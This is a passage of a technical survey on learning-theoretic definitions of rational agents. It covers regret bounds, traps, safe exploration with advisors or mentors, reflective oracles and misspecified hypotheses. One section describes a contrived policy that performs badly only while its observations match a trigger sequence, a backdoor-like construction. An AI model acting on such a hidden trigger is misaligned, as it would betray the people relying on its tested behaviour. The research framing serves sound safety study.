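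The restarts are a more serious limitation for a definition of rationality, because an agent that lives only once can't treat its life as a series of independent rounds. A later section describes a version of the coefficient for set-valued hypotheses.

### Computation

A regret bound can hold for an agent that needs too much computation to run. Kosoy distinguishes two levels of feasibility. An algorithm is weakly feasible if its running time is polynomial in the number of hypotheses or, roughly equivalently, exponential in the description length of the true one. Posterior sampling over a thousand MDPs, each small enough to solve, is weakly feasible. But a weakly feasible algorithm can still be impractical if the hypotheses include every description of a given length, since there are about a trillion 40-bit descriptions and each further bit doubles that number.

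An algorithm is strongly feasible if it runs in polynomial time even when the hypothesis class is far too large to list. UCRL2 is strongly feasible for small MDPs. There are infinitely many MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions, but the agent doesn't have to enumerate them, because a table of counts and margins describes its whole confidence set. Boone and Zhang's algorithm, run with the same margins as UCRL2, takes on the order of $DS^3AT$ operations. This approach doesn't work for the row of 100 cells, because the table would need $2^{100}$ rows, more than any computer could store.

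Kosoy plans to work out first what an agent could learn with unlimited computation, then what is weakly feasible, and finally what is strongly feasible. One reason to leave strong feasibility until last is that its theory is incomplete. Finding a neural network that exactly fits a set of data is NP-complete in general, so probably no algorithm can always do it in polynomial time, yet people routinely train large networks successfully. Presumably practical problems have some structure that makes them easier, but theorists haven't fully identified it.

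*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists the classes of environments for which polynomial-time algorithms can come close to Bayes-optimal play, including MDPs with few states and MDPs whose dynamics are linear in known features. The priors on these classes usually don't favour simple environments, and the classes are too limited to describe the real world in any detail. They also exclude traps. When traps are allowed, even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard for a small number of deterministic hypotheses.

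## Irreversible mistakes and what remains of the guarantee

The rates in the last section apply only where an agent can recover from its mistakes. Suppose instead that an agent must open one of two doors on its first step and can never go back. In environment X, door A gives a reward of 1 at every step, including the first, and door B never gives any. In environment Y, the rewards are swapped.

The best policy for either environment earns a total of 1. If a policy opens door A with probability $p$, its regrets are therefore

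$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,X,\gamma)=1-p,\qquad \mathrm{Reg}(\pi,Y,\gamma)=p.$$

The two regrets add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. This is true at every discount factor γ, even if $p$ is chosen separately for each γ. A bird that pulls the wrong lever once loses at most 1−γ, which hardly matters if the bird is patient, but an agent that opens the wrong door loses everything, however patient it is.

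A family of policies that learned a larger class containing X and Y would also have to learn X and Y, so no such class is learnable. Short programs can simulate both environments, so the class of all computable environments is unlearnable. AIXI opens whichever door its prior favours, and its regret is 1 in the environment where that door is the wrong one. Even a strong and mostly correct prior leaves some regret, however patient the agent is. An agent that is 99% sure of X has a Bayesian regret of 0.01, which remains 0.01 in the limit as γ approaches 1.

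### A coin inside the environment

Now suppose there is only one environment, Z. When the agent opens a door, a fair coin flip determines which of the two doors gives the reward. Every policy has the same expected total reward in Z, 1/2, so every policy has zero regret.

Yet an agent in Z has the same prospects as an agent that gives X and Y equal weight. Whichever door either agent opens, it has a 50% chance of permanent reward and a 50% chance of nothing, and it expects the same observations with the same probabilities. The agent's expected reward is 1/2 in both cases, so its Bayesian regret differs only because the benchmark differs. If X and Y are separate environments, the benchmark policy always opens the door with the reward, and its expected reward is 1. If the coin is inside the environment, no policy can choose a door based on the coin's result, so the benchmark's expected reward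 is 1/2. For the same reason, door B is a trap in X, but neither door is a trap in Z.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes this as a difference between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which environment is real, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance within an environment. Expected reward under a prior doesn't depend on how we divide uncertainty between the two, but regret does.

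This leaves a lot of freedom to whoever sets up the problem. We can merge any hypothesis class into a single environment that picks a member at random according to the prior. The Bayes-optimal policy then has no regret, even if it belongs to the impatient agent from an earlier section that never tries the risky action. We can also split one environment into many. If the agent has to guess a fair coin toss at every step, no policy has any regret, but if we treat each infinite sequence of tosses as a separate environment, we get the unlearnable class of digit sequences from an earlier section.

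Before we can use a regret bound as a test of rationality, we have to decide which facts the agent ought to find out. Kosoy suggests borrowing an idea from algorithmic statistics, which separates the regular part of a description from the random part. An object can be described by a program plus an input. Its sophistication is the length of the shortest program among the descriptions whose combined length is nearly as short as possible. Adding a random 60-digit password to an environment makes its description longer but adds almost nothing to its sophistication.

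Kosoy hopes for regret bounds that treat the regular part of an environment as something to learn and the random part as chance, but has not proved any. The position of the door that gives the reward would presumably count as chance too, since nothing else in the environment helps to predict it. Such a bound would not count opening the wrong door against the agent, but it wouldn't make the agent safer.

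### Planning when mistakes are final

One could drop regret and require only that the agent be Bayes-optimal, a requirement that is meaningful with or without traps. But when there are traps, even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard for a small number of deterministic hypotheses, as the last section mentioned. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adds that the problem remains hard when each hypothesis is an MDP with few states.

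A lock that can jam shows where the difficulty comes from. The lock takes 50 presses, each left or right. The agent has 200 equally likely hypotheses about how it works, and each specifies the correct button for three of the 50 presses. As soon as the agent gets one of the three right, the lock opens and gives a reward of 1 per step forever. If it gets all three wrong, the lock jams permanently after the last press.

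Opening the lock is trivial under any single hypothesis. But the agent sees nothing until the lock opens, so its plan is a single sequence of 50 presses. For a patient agent, the best plan is a sequence that opens the lock under as many of the hypotheses as possible. Finding one is a standard NP-hard problem called maximum 3-satisfiability, and here there are about $10^{15}$ possible sequences.

If the lock reset itself instead of jamming, the agent would need almost no planning. It could press left 50 times and, if that failed, press right 50 times. Whichever hypothesis is true, one of the two attempts would work. This is why simple methods like posterior sampling are enough for an agent that can recover from its mistakes. When mistakes are irreversible, the agent has to weigh all its hypotheses against each other before it acts.

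Random presses open the jamming lock with probability 7/8, so an agent can sometimes get a good share of the best reward without finding the best plan. Kosoy leaves open how large a share an efficient algorithm could guarantee in general.

### Agents that try everything

Asymptotic optimality does not penalize damage already done, so an agent can satisfy it whichever door it opens. But if the agent can still reach dangers, the requirement leads it into them.

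*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* proves this under what Cohen, Catt and Hutter call the No Heaven assumption, which is that in the true environment the value of the agent's future never approaches its maximum of 1. Their theorem states that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then with probability 1 any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, from some time on, the agent has no recognisable opportunity to bring it about with more than a negligible probability. For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, the theorem covers events that remain accessible at a positive fraction of all steps.

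The event can be the agent's own destruction. As in Leike's argument for exploring every trap, there might be treasure inside, but here a single try is not enough. However often the agent has tried a dangerous course of action, there is a computable environment in which one more try would bring the maximum reward forever. So if the opportunity keeps coming back, the agent must take it infinitely often. If each try has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the probability that it survives 1,000 tries is at most about 0.00004, and this probability approaches zero as the number of tries grows.

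The agent can avoid destroying itself only by losing the ability to do so. A chess program never had that ability, but an agent acting freely in the physical world would have to lose most of its other abilities too, which is why Cohen, Catt and Hutter call such an agent incapacitated.

Learning theorists already knew that algorithms designed for low regret in recoverable MDPs fall into traps when the environment contains them. The new result is stronger because it assumes only asymptotic optimality, a much weaker requirement than low regret. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous.

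A Bayes-optimal agent can also decide to stop exploring. In one example, one action always pays 0.5, and another either pays nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or never pays. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the second action never paying, and its discount factor is 0.9. On the first step, trying the uncertain action once and keeping to it if it pays has an expected value of 0.5875, which is better than 0.5. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never pay rises to 99%. Another try is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent stops exploring. This violates asymptotic optimality, but it seems sensible in an environment with real dangers.

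### Evidence before commitment

Traps don't always make a class unlearnable, because the agent can sometimes identify them safely. Suppose opening the wrong door is still irreversible, but the agent can listen at door A before choosing. Each time it listens, it has a 3/4 probability of hearing correctly which door gives reward. If it listens 101 times and follows the majority, it opens the wrong door with probability less than one in a million. At γ = 0.9999, listening reduces the total reward by about 1%, and this share goes to zero as γ approaches 1.

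*When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) turns this into a general condition. The agent must keep the probability of any safety violation below a small limit in every environment it considers plausible, and its regret is measured against the best safe policy for the true environment. An action is a commitment if it leaves no safe way to continue in some plausible environment. The agent needs the evidence that justifies a commitment before making it, because what the action reveals comes too late. In the plain two-door example, opening either door is a commitment, and the agent has no evidence beforehand.

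In Saligrama's main example, a controller can get some, but limited, evidence about whether a machine is worn. The machine runs at a power $u$ between 0 and 1 and earns $u$ per step. If it is worn, each step uses up $u^2$ of a fixed heat allowance that never recovers, and exceeding the allowance wrecks the machine. A healthy machine doesn't heat up. After each step, the controller sees a sensor reading, which is $u$ plus noise for a worn machine and only noise for a healthy one.

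Suppose the allowance is 2, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the machine runs for 10,000 steps. A healthy machine can safely run at full power and earn 10,000. The best safe plan for a worn machine spreads the allowance evenly and earns about 141. Running at lower power doesn't let the controller learn more before it uses up the allowance, because heat and evidence both grow with $u^2$. By then, the evidence has typically shifted the odds between the two machines by a factor of only about 3. If the risk of wrecking a worn machine has to stay below one in 100 million (Saligrama's usual limit, $1/T^2$), the odds have to shift by a factor of roughly 100 million before the controller can exceed the allowance.

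With these numbers, Saligrama's theorem implies that the controller of a healthy machine exceeds the allowance with probability at most about 7%. It therefore misses more than 90% of the reward it could have earned. A longer run makes this worse, because the evidence the controller needs grows with $\log T$ while the evidence it can get stays fixed. Much lower regret is possible when a safe experiment can be repeated and stays informative. In an example where braking as hard as possible is both safe and informative, regret over $T$ steps is of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$.

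*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes a weaker benchmark for such cases. The agent starts with some actions it knows are safe in every state they can lead to. Trying them may reveal other safe actions, which may reveal more in turn. The benchmark compares the agent's performance with that of the best policy that uses only actions the agent can discover to be safe in this way. Under this standard, a controller that earned 141 from a healthy machine would have almost no regret, because it had no safe way to find out that full power was harmless.

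That seems fair to the controller, but the guarantee is limited by the set of actions the agent can discover. With a rich prior, some hypothesis nearly always remains under which a new action is fatal, so the agent can establish safety only approximately. Kosoy suggests requiring good performance only once the agent's beliefs come close to a prior that allows safe discovery.

A known safe action may also teach the agent nothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that sees an input at each step and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy. Abstaining reveals nothing about what the policy would have earned. Following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose an arbitrarily large amount in a single step. The agent knows one input where the policy does well, and it can assume that the policy's reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of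 distance between inputs.

The algorithm follows the policy only in a trusted region around the familiar input, and only where past results haven't shown it to be harmful. The region is larger for longer horizons. If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, regret per step goes to zero, though the bound grows exponentially with the number of features that describe an input.

Caution fails when every input is far from the familiar ones. Suppose there are 100 steps, $L$ is 1 and every input lies at a distance of 100. The policy might earn 1 at every step or −99 at every step. The agent could lose 99 by trying it once, or miss out on 100 by always abstaining. If both cases are equally likely, the agent's expected total regret is about 50 whichever it chooses.

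### Learning from an advisor

When an agent can't get enough evidence safely, somebody else may already have it. The forum post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, by one of the people who proved the theorem about destroyed agents, argues that because exploration isn't safe, a person or some other trusted entity should do it for the agent.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, proves a regret bound for an agent that can either act itself or let an advisor act at each step. The agent then sees what happened, including any action the advisor took. The environment is an MDP with finitely many states and actions. The advisor must be what Kosoy calls ε-sane, which means that in every state it never takes an action that loses long-run value, and it takes a long-run optimal action with probability greater than ε.

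Each of the agent's hypotheses pairs an MDP with a policy for the advisor. In the two-door example, the hypotheses are X with an advisor who opens door A, and Y with an advisor who opens door B. The agent can't rule out either hypothesis, and for each door there is a hypothesis in which the advisor would never open it. So the agent delegates, the advisor opens the right door, and the regret is zero. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the hypothesis class no longer contains X with an advisor who opens door B.

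The general algorithm applies posterior sampling to these pairs and adds a safety check. Before each action, the agent checks whether any remaining pair has an advisor who would never take that action in the current state, and delegates if one does. The agent also discards pairs whose probability falls below a threshold, because remote possibilities could otherwise keep it delegating forever. Discarding them means it sometimes takes a small risk.

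An agent that always delegated would also be safe, but its regret might never shrink. In a bandit, for instance, no action is a trap, so an advisor who pulls levers at random can be ε-sane. Kosoy's agent outperforms such an advisor and approaches the best policy for the true MDP. Its regret is of order $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, and the number of delegations is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. At an effective horizon of 100 million steps, these powers are 0.01 and 100.

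The bounds contain large factors. In the regret bound, the factor grows slightly faster than $N^{3/2}$, where $N$ is the number of pairs. Suppose there are 10 pairs and five actions, ε is 0.1, and a recoverable mistake loses about nine steps' worth of reward. If the unspecified constant in the bound is 1, the bound falls below 0.1 only at a horizon of about 3.5 trillion steps. The agent also has to set its parameters in advance for a particular discount factor.

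Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, ignore ordinary reward and consider only whether the agent avoids catastrophe. The agent's payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. Its score is the product of these payoffs, which is its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. A 1% risk at each step adds only 0.01 to average regret, but over 10,000 steps it reduces that chance to about $2\times10^{-44}$. The paper therefore requires total regret, not just average regret per step, to go to zero as the number of steps $T$ grows.

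The agent never sees its payoffs, because in practice one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns by asking a mentor to show what they would do in the current situation, and its regret is measured against the mentor. The key assumption, local generalisation, is that copying what the mentor would do in a similar situation adds risk at most proportional to the distance between the two situations.

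This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm whose rate of queries falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The agent must also know a set of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough that it could be learned if mistakes were harmless. The agent then needs to query the mentor less and less often, and its total regret goes to zero.

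A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025), reintroduces reward. It allows an MDP with traps and infinitely many states, so the agent may never see the same state twice. The agent uses a standard learning algorithm to predict what the mentor would do. It follows the prediction if the mentor has already taken that action in a nearby state, and otherwise it asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions.

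Their regret compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and then acts independently, so an agent that opens the wrong door keeps losing reward for as long as the mentor benefits from opening the right one. To bound this regret, they use the earlier guarantee, which applies to every suitable payoff function at once because the agent never sees payoffs. Some of these functions encode where each action leads, so the agent is about as likely as the mentor to reach any given set of states. Its total regret is then at most $T+1$ times its regret for catastrophes.

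If $n$ features describe a state, total regret and the number of queries are both of order

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. With two features, and with all constants set to 1, the agent is down to one query in ten steps after a million steps. With ten features, it still asks about half the time. The agent must also be able to measure the distance between states perfectly, which amounts to always recognising an unfamiliar situation. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to do this reliably.

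Unlike Kosoy's agent, this one doesn't need a short list of hypotheses or a posterior over them, but its guarantee is weaker. It is only guaranteed to match the mentor, so if the mentor is safe but mediocre, the agent may be mediocre too. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* introduces Mentee, an agent with a similar limitation. Mentee works in any computable environment and defers to a mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor and stops deferring, but the theorem gives no rate of convergence.

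### Where the advisor's knowledge comes from

Relying on an advisor who already knows how to avoid traps seems only to move the problem to the advisor. This may not matter to someone building a machine because, as Kosoy points out, people who can do a task already have the knowledge it requires, and the difficulty is passing it on. But a general definition of acting well can't rely on another agent that already acts well enough to be safe.

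A reader of Kosoy's 2018 proposal raised the practical worry that an advisor who acts sensibly alone may not do so halfway through a plan that the agent devised. For example, a person who doesn't understand nuclear reactors can't judge the next step in building one. Kosoy answered that the advisor could keep a written record of their reasoning, which the agent would learn to continue. The advisor would never build a reactor without first reading an explanation of how it worked, so the agent would learn to write the explanation first.

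Kosoy had already raised the larger objection in the 2018 proposal. Children explore freely while their parents keep them from serious harm, and the parents learned about many dangers from earlier generations. Evolution supplied some of the knowledge through DNA. But if we treat humanity as a single agent, or evolution as a learning process, neither has an earlier teacher to learn the dangers from.

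Kosoy's tentative explanation is that humanity lives in a fairly favourable world. One person or a small group can rarely lead everyone into a trap, and large numbers of people rarely agree to try the same unusual thing at once. A fatal mistake by one person is then like a failed episode in a learning problem with restarts, and the survivors can learn from it. Physics may help too, since much damage stays local and the sun steadily supplies energy to repair it. Kosoy added that this explanation gives little reason for optimism about AI risk.

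Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who sees traps as a reason to abandon regret as a criterion, replied that people also avoid traps by thinking ahead. For example, nobody learned to prevent nuclear war by trial and error. The decision to phase out CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, depended on scientific knowledge that no individual could have acquired alone. Taylor also noted that most species have gone extinct, which suggests that the world is less forgiving of mistakes. Kosoy answered that countries acted on CFCs only after some damage was apparent, and that CFCs never gave a small group the power to destroy humanity.

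Kosoy then proposed a version of the hypothesis that allows for foresight. The world may contain terrible traps, as long as an agent can learn about each one before reaching it. Evolution, human culture and individual thought would form a series of increasingly powerful learners, each starting with what the earlier ones had found out. The world is favourable if every learner in the series rarely falls into a trap when it starts with that knowledge. On this account, nobody has to try nuclear war to learn that it would be disastrous, because people knew enough to expect disaster before they were able to cause it.

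This condition is hard to state without making it trivial. In any learnable class, the algorithm that learns it already avoids serious traps, so a safe starting policy always exists. The condition excludes a learnable class only if the starting policy must also be simple, for instance by requiring little computation.

The condition also can't apply to environments one at a time. X is learnable by itself, since the policy "open door A" has no regret there, and so is Y, but a class that contains both is not. An assumption that the world is favourable has to exclude at least one of them, and since the doors differ only in their labels, any principled version would exclude both. The criterion would then set no standard for an agent that did have to choose between two such doors.

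## When the true environment is outside the hypothesis class

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. For an agent in the physical world, this is almost certainly false, because simulating a world that contains the agent takes more computation than the agent has. A faster computer wouldn't help, since it would be part of the world too. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adds that the agent usually needs to be able to simulate its hypotheses, because to come close to Bayes-optimal play it has to find a nearly optimal policy for each one.

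There is also a logical obstacle to an agent having a perfect model of a world that contains it. The agent could look up what the model predicted it would do next and then do something else, making the prediction false.

### Agents that model each other

Other agents cause the same difficulty. If Alice and Bob each predict the other by simulation, then Alice has to simulate Bob simulating Alice, and the calculation never ends.

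A prior has a grain of truth if it gives the true environment a positive weight. However small this weight is, the agent's forecasts about the results of the policy it follows converge to the correct ones, by a 1962 theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. When several agents learn about each other, the grain-of-truth problem is to find a set of policies that the agents can consider possible and that includes each agent's best response to its beliefs. The set of all computable policies is too small because the best response to a prior over all of them is, like AIXI, uncomputable.

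Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proposed a solution that uses a reflective oracle. As Kusum (2026) defines it in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, a program can query the oracle about whether some program, which may itself use the same oracle, outputs 1 with probability above a given number $p$. The oracle returns yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below. If the two are equal, it may return a random answer.

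The random answers prevent contradictions. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, and then does the opposite of what the answer implies. Neither a definite yes nor a definite no could be correct. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is consistent with the oracle's rules. An agent with a reflective oracle can have a prior over all programs that use the oracle. The agent is itself such a program, so other agents with the same prior give it positive weight.

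However, many different oracles fit the definition. Suppose another program queries the oracle with the same question about itself and outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. One reflective oracle can always answer yes and another always no, and both are right about the program that uses them. The solution requires all agents to use the same oracle, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objects that somebody would have to coordinate their designs centrally. No computer can fully implement a reflective oracle either. At best, a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the oracle's answers, but it can never determine whether they have settled.

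### Low regret inside the class and high regret outside it

In some simple cases, a policy that learns a large class of environments does very badly in environments just outside it.

Suppose an agent guesses coin flips, earns 1 for each correct guess, and considers only coins with a fixed bias. If it starts with a uniform prior over biases and sees $k$ heads in $n$ flips, it gives heads a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$ on the next flip, by Laplace's rule of succession. The agent always guesses the more probable side, and it learns the bias of any coin in its class.

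If the flips alternate between heads and tails, the agent's estimate converges to 1/2, which is as close to the truth as any coin can come. But suppose they come in runs of doubling length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After 2,047 flips, the agent has seen 1,365 heads and gives heads a probability of 2/3, but the next 2,048 flips are all tails. Tails take about a third of that run to catch up with heads. By its end, the agent gives tails a probability of 2/3, just before an even longer run of heads. The agent gets the first third of every run wrong, and its regret stays at about 0.415 however patient it is. An agent that always guessed the previous result would make only about 20 mistakes in the first million flips.

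*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes an agent that, unlike this one, isn't doing anything sensible. It knows that its good action always earns 1 and its bad action always earns 0. At each step it also sees a bit that has no effect on its reward. Its hypotheses are all bandits, so it assumes that the probability of each bit depends only on its current action. The agent plays the bad action as long as the bits alternate 0, 1, 0, 1. Once the pattern breaks, it switches permanently to the good action.

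In any bandit, the pattern soon breaks. If each bit is a fair coin flip, the agent plays the bad action twice on average, and even in the worst bandit the average is about 2.2. The agent's regret is therefore at most about 2.2(1−γ) over the whole class, better than the earlier square-root rates. But if the bits alternate forever, the agent always plays the bad action and its regret is 1, the highest possible. A little noise in the environment wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since a similar policy could tolerate occasional breaks in the pattern.

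A larger hypothesis class solves this particular problem. An environment with two states can produce alternating bits, so an agent that learns every communicating POMDP with finitely many states must play well there. But the same construction works with a different sequence. Suppose the bit at step $n$ is 1 if $n$ is square-free, meaning that no square number above 1 divides it, and 0 otherwise. The sequence begins 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. It never settles into a repeating cycle, so in any environment with finitely many states, the probability that the bits keep matching it tends to zero as the number of steps grows. A policy that plays the bad action while the bits match this sequence can therefore learn the whole class, but its regret is 1 in an environment that produces the sequence.

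*Performance guarantees* acknowledges that these policies are contrived, and it isn't clear why any training process would produce one. A random string of bits would hardly matter as a trigger, since the agent would almost never encounter it. But a sequence can be very improbable under all of the agent's hypotheses and still be simple enough for the real world to produce. Low regret over the class does not rule out such policies, so it is too weak on its own as a criterion of rationality.

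Bayes-optimality is stricter and sometimes rules them out. Suppose the agent is certain that its actions don't affect the bits, and gives every finite sequence of bits nonzero probability. A Bayes-optimal agent then never plays the bad action, because playing the good one instead would always increase its expected reward.

### A promise that is always false

A Bayes-optimal agent loses this protection if it thinks its actions might affect what it observes. Another example from *Performance guarantees*, with specific numbers added here, shows how. At each step, the agent earns 1/2 if it plays action A and nothing if it plays B, plus another 1/2 if the bit it observes is a 1. The bits don't actually depend on its actions, so it should always play A.

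But the bits repeatedly spell out a message in Morse code. At some step $s$, the message says that if the agent plays B until step $2s$, it will see only 1s for the next $4s$ steps. At step $2s$ the 1s don't appear, and a new message says the same thing with $2s$ in place of $s$.

The agent has one hypothesis in which the first promise is true, another in which the first is false and the second is true, and so on. Each of these has a tenth of the prior weight of the one before, and all the agent's other hypotheses make such messages extremely unlikely. Each time a promise fails, the agent is therefore 90% sure that the next one is true. If it plays B, it loses 1/2 per step for $s$ steps. If the promise is true, it then gains 1/4 per step for $4s$ steps, since about half the bits would be 1s anyway. Before discounting, the agent expects to gain $0.9s$ and lose $0.5s$, so it plays B.

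Discounting makes the agent stop complying once $s$ exceeds about a quarter of its effective horizon. By then it has played B for between a quarter and half of that horizon, so its regret is between 0.11 and 0.20 however patient it is.

None of the promises involves a trap, since each affects only a limited number of steps. The class can be learnable, and if it is, the agent learns it. The agent keeps complying because the class contains no hypothesis in which every promise is false. If the agent gave such a hypothesis a weight of even one in a million, it would stop complying after six broken promises.

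The example also depends on an odd prior. A prior that favours simple environments would presumably give similar weight to environments where the agent gets the 1s only if it does the opposite of the instructions in the message.

### Patterns in an otherwise unpredictable sequence

More is known about the simpler problem of prediction, where forecasts don't affect the data. Solomonoff's predictor uses the same kind of simplicity prior as AIXI. If a program of $k$ bits generates the sequence, the probabilities the predictor gives to wrong bits add up to at most about $0.69k$, plus a constant, over the infinite sequence.

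Now suppose that every even bit repeats the odd bit before it, but the odd bits follow no computable rule. No computable hypothesis then describes the whole sequence, though the repetition is easy to notice. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) proves that Solomonoff's predictor still learns the repetition. More generally, suppose a computable rule predicts infinitely many of the bits, always correctly, and makes no prediction for the rest. The probability that Solomonoff's predictor gives to the correct value of each bit the rule predicts then converges to 1 along the sequence.

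This holds only if the predictor is normalised. Some programs output a few bits and then run forever without producing another. Solomonoff's original predictor therefore assigns some probability to the sequence stopping, so its probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to less than 1. Normalising rescales them to add up to 1. Lattimore and colleagues show that without this step, there are sequences in which each even bit repeats the bit before it, yet the probability forecast for the correct even bit does not converge to 1.

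Their proof relies on an unpublished result and gives no rate. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) proves the first bounds. The errors on repeated bits can have an infinite sum, although the sum of their squares is always finite. So the predictor can assign a probability close to 1 to a match in each next pair, even though multiplying these probabilities gives the pattern zero probability of lasting forever. Any computable random source produces the sequences that cause this with probability zero.

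For a general pattern that a $k$-bit program can check, Bauwens and Kuznetsov's bound on the sum of squared errors grows like $4^k$, ignoring smaller factors. For $k=20$, this is about a trillion. They don't know whether a polynomial bound is possible in general, but they prove one for classification, where the sequence consists of arbitrary inputs, each followed by a label that a $k$-bit program computes from the input. If the program's running time stays within a fixed computable limit, the sum of squared errors on the labels is of order $k^3$, up to logarithmic factors. An agent could therefore learn to label images without a good model of where the images come from.

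Lattimore and colleagues also asked whether the predictor can learn random patterns. For example, the even bits might be 1 with probability 2/3, independently of everything else, while the odd bits are arbitrary. Kusum proves that a version of the predictor whose hypotheses are programs with a reflective oracle can learn such patterns. The question remains open for Solomonoff's own predictor.

The proof works because the new predictor's hypotheses can use its own forecasts. For example, one hypothesis assigns probability 2/3 to a 1 on each even bit and copies the predictor's forecasts on odd bits. This hypothesis is in the class, so the predictor can't do much worse than it overall. The two make identical forecasts on odd bits, so the predictor can't do much worse on even bits. If the pattern's description and a constant from the proof add up to 100 bits, then on average at most about 3,500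 of the predictor's even-bit forecasts are off by more than 0.1. Solomonoff's predictor has no such hypothesis in its class, because its own forecasts are uncomputable.

Good forecasts don't determine how an agent will act. *Performance guarantees* leaves open whether an agent with a suitable simplicity prior would stop believing the false promises. Even a small probability that a promise is true can affect the agent's choices if the promised reward is large enough.

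### Bayesian mixtures and other predictors

In *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors*, Ryabko (2019) asks more generally how well a Bayesian predictor can do compared with any other. He scores forecasts by log loss, under which a forecaster that gives probability $p$ to what happens next loses $\log_2(1/p)$ bits.

For a countable class, the Bayesian mixture has a guarantee that holds for any data. If a hypothesis has prior weight $w$, the mixture gives every sequence at least $w$ times the probability that the hypothesis gives it. The mixture's total log loss is therefore at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits higher than the hypothesis's. For a weight of one in a thousand, that is about 10 bits, however long the sequence. But the guarantee only compares the mixture with its own hypotheses, which may all predict poorly. This happens, for example, when an agent that considers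 only coin flips observes alternating runs of heads and tails that double in length.

If an uncountable class contains the true source, Ryabko proves that Bayesian prediction is nearly as good as any other method. For any predictor, there is a mixture of countably many members of the class whose expected total loss after $n$ steps is at most about $8\log_2 n$ bits higher than the predictor's, whichever member is the true source. For a million steps, this is about 160 bits.

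If the source is outside the class, every Bayesian mixture can fail where another predictor succeeds. In Ryabko's counterexample, each hypothesis has its own infinite sequence of 0s and 1s in which, say, 11% of the digits are 1s. As long as the data match its sequence, the hypothesis assigns probability 0.11 to the next digit being 1. After the first mismatch, it predicts the symbol 2 forever.

Suppose the data are one of these sequences. The matching hypothesis loses about half a bit per digit, and so does a simple forecaster that always gives 1 a probability of 0.11. A Bayesian mixture loses on average half a bit more per digit than the matching hypothesis, whatever its prior, because the number of candidate hypotheses grows exponentially with the length of the data. After 1,000 digits, the mixture has lost about 1,000 bits, compared with about 500 for the simple forecaster. No mixture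 of the class's members can match the simple forecaster, which is outside the class.

Ryabko recommends enlarging the class until it contains the true source, even if the average loss then never goes to zero. Any part of the data that nobody understands can be treated as an arbitrary sequence. This is good advice for forecasting as well as possible. But no agent can learn the class of all digit sequences, so an agent that followed Ryabko's advice could have the true source in its class and still have no regret bound that goes to zero.

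### Bounds with a penalty for misfit

Another approach is to keep the class small and ask how much regret the agent has if the true environment is close to it. The usual form of such a bound is

$$R_T\le f(T)+c\,\varepsilon\,T,$$

where $R_T$ is the total regret after $T$ steps, $f(T)$ grows more slowly than $T$, ε is the distance from the true environment to the class, and $c$ is a factor that amplifies this misfit. In the long run, the bound on average regret is $c\varepsilon$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the guarantee is empty if $c\varepsilon$ is 1 or more. A more patient agent can reduce the first term's share of its regret but not the second's. (Later sections describe two other responses, which are to compare the agent with fixed strategies in hindsight and to use hypotheses that describe only part of the environment.)

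The size of $c$ depends on how we measure distance. Suppose some hypothesis ν gives nearly the right probabilities for the next observation after every history, so that no event's probability is off by more than ε. Each step then adds at most ε to the chance that events in ν and in the true environment μ diverge. For any policy, the expected total rewards in the two environments differ by at most ε/(1−γ), which gives

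$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\mu,\gamma)\le\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\nu,\gamma)+\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The penalty grows with the effective horizon. If ε is 0.001, the bound is empty for any horizon of 500 steps or more.

A small error can do this much harm. Suppose an agent can run a machine for a reward of 1 per step or take a wage of 0.5 per step. It believes the machine never breaks, but each step of use has a 0.1% chance of breaking it permanently. If the agent has an effective horizon of 10,000 steps and always runs the machine, it has no regret under its hypothesis, but its discounted average reward is only about 0.09 per step, compared with 0.5 from the wage.

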